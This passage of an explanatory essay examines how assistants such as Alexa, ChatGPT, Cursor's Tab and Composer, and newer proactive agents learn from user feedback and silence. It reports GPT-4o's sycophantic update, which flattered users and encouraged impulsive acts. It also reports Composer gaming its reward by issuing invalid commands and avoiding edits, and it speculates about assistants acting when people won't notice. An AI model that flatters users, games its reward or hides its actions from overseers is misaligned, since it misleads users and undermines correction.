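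If somebody turns the light back on, Alexa has a good chance of detecting it. Grossman writes that hunches draw on how people use their devices as well as on what they say, and that connected lights report when they go on and off. The correction also shows which setting the person wanted at that moment, because a simple light has only one other state, whereas seven other temperatures remain possible when Anna merely cancels a heating change. For lights, then, the missing data come almost entirely from nights when nobody corrects the mistake.

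Amazon also avoided one conflict between customers' stated preferences and Alexa's predictions. If a customer sets a temperature schedule for a Honeywell Home thermostat in the manufacturer's app, Hunches turns off for that device, so Alexa doesn't adjust the schedule.

### What Amazon's percentages count

Amazon reported in *Our Vision* (2021) that one in four Alexa smart-home interactions were unprompted. After its product launch in autumn 2022, it estimated the share at more than 30%. In 2023 it gave a figure of 40%, but for smart-home "actions" rather than interactions. The company doesn't seem to have published a newer figure.

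These numbers are weaker evidence of lost requests than they appear. The first two explicitly include Routines, which are sequences of actions that customers set up in advance. One of Amazon's examples is a spoken instruction to turn off a sound machine, open the blinds, turn on the bedroom lights and make coffee at eight every morning. A customer who gives this instruction has stated an unusually detailed preference. If Amazon counts each step separately, one four-step daily Routine produces 120 unprompted actions in a 30-day month, none of which is a prediction. Amazon said that nearly 90% of daily Routines started without the customer saying anything, but it has never said what share of the total comes from Hunches.

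The share of actions that Alexa starts on its own can also grow while people ask as much as ever. If a household makes 60 spoken requests a week and Alexa starts another 20 actions, Alexa's share is 25%. If the automatic actions double to 40 and the household still makes 60 requests, the share rises to 40%.

Routines keep running after people's wishes have changed, a weakness they share with predictions. The Honeywell logs suggest that this happens often with heating. But a Routine's repetition doesn't count as new evidence that the customer still wants it unless another part of the system learns from the resulting log.

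In 2021 Amazon expected its approach to mean that "you'll talk to Alexa less, or in some cases not at all". But Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reported that customers of Alexa+, the version built on generative AI, were engaging with it two to three times as much and for a wider range of tasks. The company didn't say how it measured engagement, or whether people gave more instructions for their lights and heating in particular. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that automation in one part of the home reduces the total amount people say.

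People may talk more to an assistant yet state fewer exact preferences. In 2023, Amazon demonstrated that Alexa could raise the heating when a person said "Alexa, I'm cold." The person gives a reason, which the father did not do when he turned the dial, but does not give a temperature. Alexa has to choose one and then depends on a correction to learn whether the choice was right.

### Learning from people who repeat themselves

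When Alexa mishears someone, the person often tries again in different words, and the second attempt shows Amazon what the first one meant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used these pairs to repair requests automatically. If enough people follow "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", Alexa can learn to substitute the second for the first.

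The researchers grouped requests from three months of millions of customers' anonymised logs into sessions, in which each request came no more than 45 seconds after the last. They then calculated how often each request led to another and how often it ended in success or failure. A session counted as a failure if the person finished by telling Alexa to stop, or gave up after an error message. Every other session counted as a success, apart from a few special cases.

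This is documentary evidence for the third claim in the hypothesis, that systems count silence as approval. Ponnusamy and colleagues define success as "the absence of failure". A simple case shows why that matters. Suppose 100 people ask for a song and Alexa plays the wrong one:

| What people do | Outspoken group | Quiet group |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in clearer words | 40 | 15 |
| Say "stop" and give up | 50 | 20 |
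| Let the wrong song play | 10 | 65 |

Suppose also that the clearer request succeeds 90% of the time. In the outspoken group, the path through the clearer request succeeds 0.40 × 0.9 = 36% of the time, while the original request appears to succeed 10% of the time, so the system adopts the clearer wording. In the quiet group, the figures are 13.5% and 65%, so the system keeps the original wording and Alexa keeps playing the wrong song.

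Amazon had some protection against harmful rewrites. A separate model estimated from the request and Alexa's response whether an exchange had gone badly, and the system blocked any rewrite that did significantly worse than the original wording. This check couldn't supply rewrites that the system had missed because users stayed silent. In live tests, the rewriting method reduced the rate of faulty exchanges by more than 30% among the requests it rewrote, and successful rewrites outnumbered harmful ones by nearly 12 to one.

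That success distorted the data Alexa learned from. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) explain how a repair can lead to its own removal. When people say "play theme", Alexa silently changes it to "play team by Lorde", and they get the song they wanted. Because they no longer need to rephrase, "play theme" looks in the logs like a request that works without repair, and the system drops the repair. The errors return, people start rephrasing again, and the system eventually relearns the repair.

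This evidence comes closer to the full hypothesis than any other from commercial products so far, but it also shows a limit to the damage. When the repair disappears, people complain again, so the system gets its evidence back. Dropping the repair works as an accidental hold-out, but every customer who says "play theme" has to put up with the error.

The obvious remedy is to credit the result to the rewritten request instead of the original. But if Alexa changes a good request for "la da dee" into "play lady", the system then attributes the bad result to the original. It may recover slowly or not at all.

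Ponnusamy and colleagues instead kept a record of both versions. Their system compares how well exchanges go with and without the rewrite, and gives the rewrite more weight the more likely it is to be an improvement. If the customer's next request sounds much like the rewrite, the weight falls, because the person is probably still trying to get the right thing. In tests, the new system reduced faulty exchanges by up to 31% relative to the old one and adapted faster when large numbers of customers changed what they wanted. The comparison requires some exchanges in which Alexa left the original request alone. If Alexa rewrote "play theme" every time, it would have only old evidence of how well the original request works.

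Both systems pool everyone's requests, so they are useful for improving the shared model but not for learning individual tastes. If most people who say "play theme" want Lorde, the system will favor Lorde even for someone who wants a piece called "Theme". Both also depend on spoken requests. When Alexa turns off the kitchen light on a hunch, Anna has made no request that she could repeat more clearly, so Alexa can learn only from whether the light comes back on.

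## Chatbots and coding tools: where training feedback comes from

When Alexa mishears a request, people often repeat it more clearly, and Amazon learns from the repetition. Chatbots get far more evidence of this kind, because people type out what they want and often react to the answer. If people asked for less, how much a chatbot would lose would depend on which steps of its training use those messages.

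### RLHF step by step

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers first train a language model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use RLHF, which has four steps.

Developers start by collecting prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined three kinds for a version of Meta's Llama model: requests from real users, prompts from annotators, and hostile prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

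Next, a person compares answers. Suppose Anna asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer A suggests blotting the stain with cold water, and answer B suggests bleach, which damages wool. The person picks A.

Developers then fit the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

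P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted the person's choice:

L = −ln P(the choice the person made)

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and it gives A a 69% chance of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the person picks A and 1.17 if the person picks B. Training then moves the two scores to reduce the loss. The push on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.31 after the expected choice (A) and 0.69 after the surprising one (B). Anna's unexpected heating requests were more informative than her expected ones for the same reason.

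The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both would leave it unchanged. A reward model trained this way can therefore learn that A is better than B, but not whether either is good. It also can't learn that Anna would have preferred no answer, unless "do nothing" is one of the options. This limitation rarely matters for a chatbot that waits for questions, but it does for a preemptive assistant, which has to decide whether to act at all.

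Finally, developers train the language model against the reward model, with updates that make high-scoring answers more likely. Most methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

score − β ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate answers per prompt. If each example was one prompt, the reward models scored about five million answers.

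| Step | What it needs | Does a user have to ask for something? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prompts | Realistic tasks | Usually, though annotators or models can write some |
| Compare answers | Somebody's judgement | Only if the judgement is to be the user's own |
| Fit the reward model | Recorded comparisons | No |
| Train against it | Prompts and a reward model | No, because developers can reuse old prompts |

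A fall in requests would therefore affect the range of prompts and the supply of users' own judgements. The loss of range may be modest. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared real ChatGPT conversations with two datasets that annotators had labelled. The real conversations scored 0.87 for variety of requests, and the annotated datasets scored 0.75 and 0.85.

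### Paid comparisons, thumbs and hearts

Developers can buy as many comparisons from annotators as they can afford and choose which prompts the annotators see. Han and colleagues used paid comparisons to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. But annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they judge answers to questions they didn't ask.

Users' own ratings don't have this problem, but they are scarce. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) report ratings from a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 programmers using an assistant inside Google. Han and colleagues counted the heart reactions people gave Meta's consumer chatbot, Meta AI.

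| Source | Signal | How often people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| *BlenderBot 3* | Thumbs up or down | About 7% of turns |
| *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* | Thumbs up or down | About 5% of replies, 19% of conversations and 31% of users |
| Nam and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations |
| Han and colleagues | Heart | About 0.1% of messages |

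These figures come from different products with different users, so they don't show a decline over time. People who try a research chatbot may expect to help test it, while a programmer with a bug to fix has little reason to stop and rate an answer. Users also had to long-press a message to give Meta AI a heart.

The studies show more about which messages get rated than about who rates them. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used one to end a chat warmly. Other people don't always agree with users' ratings. Paid judges agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes that users gave BlenderBot 3.

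Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a reply a heart. They labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so silence counted against the reply. The thermostat makes the opposite mistake when it counts Anna's silence as approval. Han's labels are wrong because a user who found an answer good would usually have left no heart. The model still predicted group behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

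In a live test, the version of the chatbot trained with the strongest incentive to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 28 more per 100,000 replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Because farewells had attracted hearts in the training data, it also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7%, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving.

Training on one explicit signal also led the chatbot to ask about half as many follow-up questions, such as how else it could help. Those questions can elicit another explicit signal, because they invite people to say what they want next.

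Some services show users two answers to their own question and ask which is better. OpenAI uses these side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small number of users. The choices can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss, and they come from the person who asked the question. But the user has to read two answers, and the method works poorly for an assistant that acts, since it can't send two versions of an email and then ask the user which one should have been sent.

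### Complaints in the next message

People who never press a thumb may still type "no, I meant the other file". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Among 223 conversations they found 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 conversations:

- In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request.
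- In 24 the user asked for a clarification that the answer should have included.
- In 18 the user said the answer was wrong and explained how.
- In 13 the user said it was wrong without explaining.
- In 9 the user praised the answer.

Complaints are more common than thanks because they are useful to the person making them. Someone who still needs the right file has a reason to correct the chatbot but gains little by thanking it. People may have less reason to correct an assistant when it has done something they never asked for and may not need.

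Don-Yehiya and colleagues also provide rare data for estimating the correction rate, c. A sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. If each piece of feedback concerned a different error, c was about 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.3 in the example of Anna's heating. But these people were only chatting with a research system and had little at stake, and newer conversations contain more than twice as much feedback.

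Estimates of how common this feedback is depend heavily on the definition. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of all user messages in the same collection as renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. They counted almost any refinement of an earlier request as feedback. "Could you add some statistics?" may be a complaint about the first answer, or the user may have thought of statistics only after reading it.

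Software also makes many mistakes when it extracts the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' program marked 134 passages in conversations they had labelled by hand. Only 58 matched the human labels, and the program missed another 43 that people had labelled. Nam and colleagues looked only for positive or negative feelings in programmers' messages and found them in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their software's labels matched human judgement in 75% of a test sample.

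### Does training on complaints help?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used their program to extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations. They trained three small models on answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals 69% to 82% of the time. The comparison was easy, because the originals hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

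In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write replacements, either after seeing the complaint or from scratch. They then trained smaller models on these replacements. One small model trained on replacements based on complaints from WildChat scored 6.9 on a set of short questions, compared with 6.4 when trained on the answers written from scratch. On longer, more detailed requests, it scored 23 when trained on the complaint-based replacements, 28 when trained on the answers written from scratch, and 26 before any of this training.

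As one explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often reveals something the user hadn't said at first. A model trained on many such cases may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its responses worse when the request was already clear. Preemptive assistants face the same risk because they act only on wishes that nobody has stated.

Praise was also flawed as feedback. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

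Jin and colleagues got better results by filtering. Their method had a model rewrite an answer in response to the user's complaint, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. On real users' questions, training with the filter raised the share of comparisons the model won by 23 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 points without it. The filter removes bad advice from users, but it can also remove good advice if the reward model scores the resulting rewrite too low.

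Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that AI judges often make this mistake. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them with or without feedback. A large model fixed 96% of the errors when it had been told how, and 86% when it hadn't. For a small model, the result depended on how much the feedback revealed:

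| Feedback given to the small model | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 60% |
| What the problem is | 66% |
| How to fix it | 81% |

The difference between the second and last rows resembles the difference between Anna pressing "undo" and naming the temperature she wants.

For real complaints where the large model had fixed the problem only with the user's help, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time. It often chose an answer with better style that still contained the fault. This may explain why Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare rewritten answers, saw little benefit from feedback. The result for real complaints is uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the software used to identify which problems the model had fixed. The experiment also tested revised answers, not models trained on them.

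All this evidence requires a conversation. In a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' data, the programmer sent one message and did not reply to the answer. When an assistant completes a task unprompted, even that first message is missing, so the provider can learn from the user's words only if the user writes back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Explicit signals can also make a model worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

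The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that developers score a model's answers with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

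A small example shows how changing the weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose Anna asks whether to quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your savings first" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| "Follow your dream" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, but with the thumbs signal at 40% the flattering answer wins.

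Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI sided with the trial users, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough from early use to change the model's instructions. Part of that evidence was user feedback, which had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI started restoring the old version the next day.

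Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the episode. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company's account was an early assessment. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Later research supports the broader concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for answers that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs up than average.

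In about 50 cases, users sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative, and then regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." A rating given when the draft appeared would have recorded their approval but not their later regret. Sharma and colleagues note that the users may also have sincerely wanted to defer to the AI, and the people who rate conversations are self-selected.

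Losing some thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore harm a provider less than one would expect from the raw count, and a provider that gave these ratings less weight might even benefit. It matters more to lose feedback that users give after seeing the consequences, such as "that message made things worse", which few rating buttons collect.

### Cursor Tab: learning when to show nothing

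Code completion tools offer help before the programmer asks for it and record how the programmer responds. In the code editor Cursor, a feature called Tab predicts the programmer's next change each time the programmer types or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Unlike Anna's requests, these are generated automatically by the software.

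Cursor trains the model on what programmers do with its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when p is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold with a benefit of 0.75 and a harm of 0.25. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

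The model learns by trial and error. Its output varies at random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training raises the probability of the choices that earned more reward. Each round of training requires users' responses to the current model, not an older one, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the responses it needs for the next round within two hours.

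The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected the other 70. In the same period, the new model would show 79 suggestions, of which they would accept about 30 and reject about 49. Programmers would get about the same amount of help with fewer interruptions, but Cursor would have about 30% fewer rejections to learn from.

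The model receives a reward of 0 for showing nothing, whether the programmer would have hated the suggestion or loved it. As in the apple-tasting problem, it gets informative feedback only when it risks a rejection by showing the suggestion. Suppose programmers accept suggested tests only 10% of the time, and the model learns to show almost none. One of them then joins a project where she would accept 60%. If the model still shows a test on 1% of the occasions when it could, the first acceptance takes 167 occasions on average. The shared model would reflect a change much sooner if it affected many programmers.

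Code completion also has an advantage over Anna's heating, because if Tab shows nothing, the programmer writes the code herself, and the editor could compare her version with the suggestion it withheld. The simplified reward leaves out this evidence, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe using it.

Silence also means something different in coding tools. A heating change takes effect if Anna ignores it, but a code suggestion disappears unless the programmer accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that logs a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule can wrongly record a rejection when someone needs 11 seconds to read a long suggestion, but it doesn't count inattention as approval.

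Tab therefore shows that acting first need not reduce explicit signals. Before code completion, programmers typing in an editor weren't telling anyone which suggestions they wanted. Tab gave them a new way to answer yes or no, because it shows a suggestion that has no effect until they accept it.

### Real-time training for coding agents

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes applying the same approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out whole coding tasks. The programmer still requests each task but no longer approves each line with a key press.

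Cursor uses billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these sessions to calculate rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks the new version against automated tests and can release it about five hours after starting. In a live comparison, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

Checking whether an edit survives is better than counting acceptances, because a programmer may accept code and delete it ten minutes later. But an edit can also survive because nobody looked at it closely, and complaints could drop because people were happier or because they had given up complaining. More edits survived and complaints fell at the same time, which makes inattention and resignation less likely explanations but doesn't rule them out.

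Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands, such as a broken instruction to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one, so the model issued them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions may have been useful, but the share of sessions with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

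In both cases, training favoured behaviour that produced no negative record. In the worked model of Anna's heating, corrections are missing because she happens to be asleep or distracted. Composer shows that a system trained on people's responses can also learn to cause gaps in the feedback, without anyone intending it. An assistant rewarded for receiving few corrections might similarly learn to act when people are unlikely to notice. There is no evidence that Tab or Composer did this, but the assistant would have the same incentive to avoid a negative record.

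Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours in the background. They also expect it to be clearer, because the programmer will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Suppose an agent makes 40 choices over an afternoon and the programmer then writes, "This is too complicated." The complaint gives useful information about the overall result, but the training method has to work out which of the 40 choices caused it. The value of such feedback also depends on how carefully people inspect the finished work, which is also a question for assistants that work unprompted.

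### What can replace a user's feedback

Developers could keep training models even if users stopped rating answers, and this is a serious objection to the hypothesis. Besides paying annotators, they can use AI feedback, in which a model, instead of a person, picks the better answer. They can write principles for a model to follow and generate training examples from them. They can also train on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

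Current practice supports much of this objection. Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated coding environments and adds real users' responses afterwards. Jin and colleagues improved a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% with simulated users who only pointed out where a solution had gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues write that developers now often use synthetic data based on written principles, although human feedback is still central.

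For questions with a right answer, substitutes for user feedback, such as test suites, can be better than users' own judgments. Test results don't depend on pleasing anyone, and tests catch errors that a satisfied user would miss. But tests can check only what somebody has specified, so a program can pass every test and still use a library the programmer dislikes or add a feature she didn't want.

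Written principles have related limits. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but the company's release process didn't include a test for it. Principles also settle only general questions, such as whether to flatter people, and not whether Anna wants a long answer or a short one.

AI judges can apply a principle to millions of answers, but they miss some of the same errors as the models they judge. In the 2026 experiment with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, and 72% when it would have needed a user's feedback. This gap may shrink for errors of fact and logic as models improve.

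Differences in taste are harder to replace. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users and found that 50% wanted full, informative answers, 36% wanted concise ones and the rest had no clear preference. If a developer collected comparisons from people with the same tastes, 58% of those with a preference would choose the long answer, and the Bradley-Terry model would score it about 0.33 points above the short one. If the answers differed in no other way, a chatbot trained to earn the highest score would give everyone the long answer, including the 36% who wanted a concise one. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the average preference more precise.

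Jin and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the reward model a summary of each user's past conversations. On a test of how well answers suited the individual, the resulting model won 61% of comparisons, against 53% for one trained with a generic reward. But the summaries came from what people had typed, and the test included only people who had at least ten conversations and had given substantial feedback. The method has much less data on someone whose assistant has made most of her requests unnecessary.

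Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much feedback is personal. They asked a model to sort real complaints by whether the advice in them should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that 48% should. Their example of the rest is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Paid raters, AI judges and written principles could all help a chatbot write a better pasta recipe, but none of them would reveal that this user is vegan. An assistant with access to the user's grocery orders might work it out, but it would be inferring the preference from behaviour instead of being told.

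## Pulse, Muse, Dots and Duet: assistants that work unprompted

Several companies now sell assistants that, with permission, can check a user's email and other accounts and start work without a new request. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet followed in September and October 2026. All four collect more explicit feedback than a thermostat does, mainly because they often propose an action before taking it.

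### Pulse: a briefing that asked for instructions

Pulse did research every night and presented the results as cards the next morning. It used the user's chats, saved memories and feedback, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). A card might suggest a quick dinner or the next step in training for a triathlon. Pulse only made suggestions, so a bad one wasted little more than the time it took to read.

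People could give a card a thumbs up or down, or press "curate" to request what they wanted to see the next day, such as news about professional tennis. Pulse could also ask questions. On one screen in the announcement, it asks what the user prefers when travelling and offers three answers. On another, it lists the topics planned for the next day and asks what else to include.

Students tested Pulse before its release, and many found it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. OpenAI responded by adding more ways to give feedback. The company gave no numbers, but its account suggests that Pulse's predictions were not good enough without explicit signals. *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, by OpenAI executive Simo, describes assistants that help without waiting for a prompt but also learn from feedback.

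Kaplan, of OpenAI, reportedly said that a user's feedback on Pulse improved only that user's next briefing, but the remark is unconfirmed. According to OpenAI's help page, Pulse interactions that became part of the conversation history could also train the shared model if the user had left on the setting "Improve the model for everyone". A card joined the history when the user saved it or asked a follow-up question, and Pulse deleted the others after a day.

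If Anna asked about one card and ignored five, the shared model could learn from that one conversation. The five ignored cards would not count as approved, which is better than treating silence as approval, as the thermostat does. But the training data would still be biased towards cards that interested people, and wouldn't show whether the other five were wrong, dull or unread.

OpenAI has since retired Pulse and directs people to scheduled tasks, which start with a user's instruction, as OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains. A post in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?* includes a prompt from Justin Bleuel, of the ChatGPT team, for recreating the briefing, with four to six relevant items at eight every morning. People who write their own version state preferences that Pulse had to infer, while those who paste in Bleuel's reveal little beyond wanting a briefing.

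### Muse: acting on details mentioned once

Muse makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working towards a person's goals after they close the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example that Muse can turn a recipe video someone has saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It can also remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations.

Saving a video is an implicit signal that can mislead. If Anna saved the recipe because it looked revolting, the grocery list is a mistake. She should catch it before she spends any money, since Muse asks before sensitive actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a separate system, Sentinel, lets low-risk tasks proceed and asks before consequential ones. Any gaps in Meta's evidence of what users want are therefore likely to be in the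 low-risk tasks, which users don't have to approve or reject.

Muse shows people a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, and they can tell it to "forget" something it has learned. Telling it to forget that a user likes spicy food corrects the profile, but doesn't add what the user likes instead. Meta's announcement doesn't mention thumbs or stars, so most explicit signals presumably come from conversation and approvals.

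People can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. Meta also planned a version for later in 2026 that encrypts conversations with a key only the user holds. Meta wouldn't be able to read those conversations, so it presumably couldn't train on them either. A provider can therefore lose preference data because of a privacy feature, even if people keep talking to its assistant.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within about six weeks, and that about a quarter used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). That is about 2.5 million people a day, which could mean that 7.5 million had given up on Muse, or that all 10 million used it every fourth day. The figures also don't show how many people were letting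 Muse work without saying anything to it, which is the group that matters here.

### Dots: read-only research and requests for approval

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer, and users set its goals and define what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval. The user never asked for dinner but gives two explicit signals, a choice between meals and a decision to buy.

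Like the paired comparisons that developers use in RLHF, the choice shows only which of the offered options a person prefers. If Anna wants soup and the dot offers pizza or curry, picking curry shows that she prefers it to pizza, but not that she would have asked for soup if she had ordered for herself.

Keverenge attributes to OpenAI the statement that dots use read-only tools for proactive background research, and *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) also reports this limit, which applies only to that research. A dot doing such research could find Anna a cheaper internet provider but couldn't switch her to it.

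The limit applies to that research, not to everything a dot does while its user is away. In other demonstrations, dots update presentations when plans change and fix software bugs, and both tasks involve changing files. The user presumably assigned this work in advance, so the dot had an explicit instruction, but that instruction could be weeks old by the time the dot acts on it.

Custom Rules let users require approval for an action or block it. With a single rule, such as one against ordering food after nine, a user can state a preference for hundreds of evenings. Users can also watch and redirect a dot's work in Activity View. OpenAI offers a 15-minute walkthrough on giving a dot context, setting expectations and refining its work with feedback, so the company evidently expects people to explain what they want.

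Assistants sometimes offer help that people wouldn't have requested. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user could hardly have asked for this refund without knowing about the sale, so the offer is a counterexample to the hypothesis's first claim, that the assistant's action replaces a request.

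OpenAI initially limited dots to its more expensive plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI has not published what it learned about requests or corrections.

### Duet: drafts for people with too much to do

Anthropic announced Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview with a waitlist. Schoon (2026), in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*, reports that it is for professionals and small-business owners and uses a person's history with Claude. Shao adds that Duet sends a morning briefing and checks connected accounts every few hours. It can look for unpaid invoices and draft reminders without a prompt, and it messages the user when it finishes a task or needs a decision.

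A draft can produce good evidence of a user's preferences even if she never comments on it. Suppose Duet writes a stern reminder to a customer who is three weeks late paying, and the business owner softens it because she has worked with the customer for years. The difference between the draft and the email she sends shows what she wanted changed. If she sends the draft unedited, she may have approved of the tone or been in a hurry.

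Duet starts with the memories and connections that people have set up in Claude, so its early predictions depend on things they said when they still had to ask. Those memories will go out of date if people then ask for less. Duet's background checks also count towards the same usage limit as ordinary chats, so even a check that finds nothing leaves users with less of their allowance for their own requests.

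The table compares the four products. A dash marks a point that the launch coverage leaves open.

| | Pulse | Muse | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts or proposes? | Proposes | Proposes, and does low-risk tasks | Proposes after its own research, and carries out assigned work | Checks accounts, drafts and follows up |
| Asks approval for | Nothing, since it only makes suggestions | Emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Purchases, refund requests and anything in Custom Rules | Decisions it needs from the user |
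| Ratings or written guidance | Thumbs, written guidance and questions | Conversation | Conversation and Custom Rules | Conversation |
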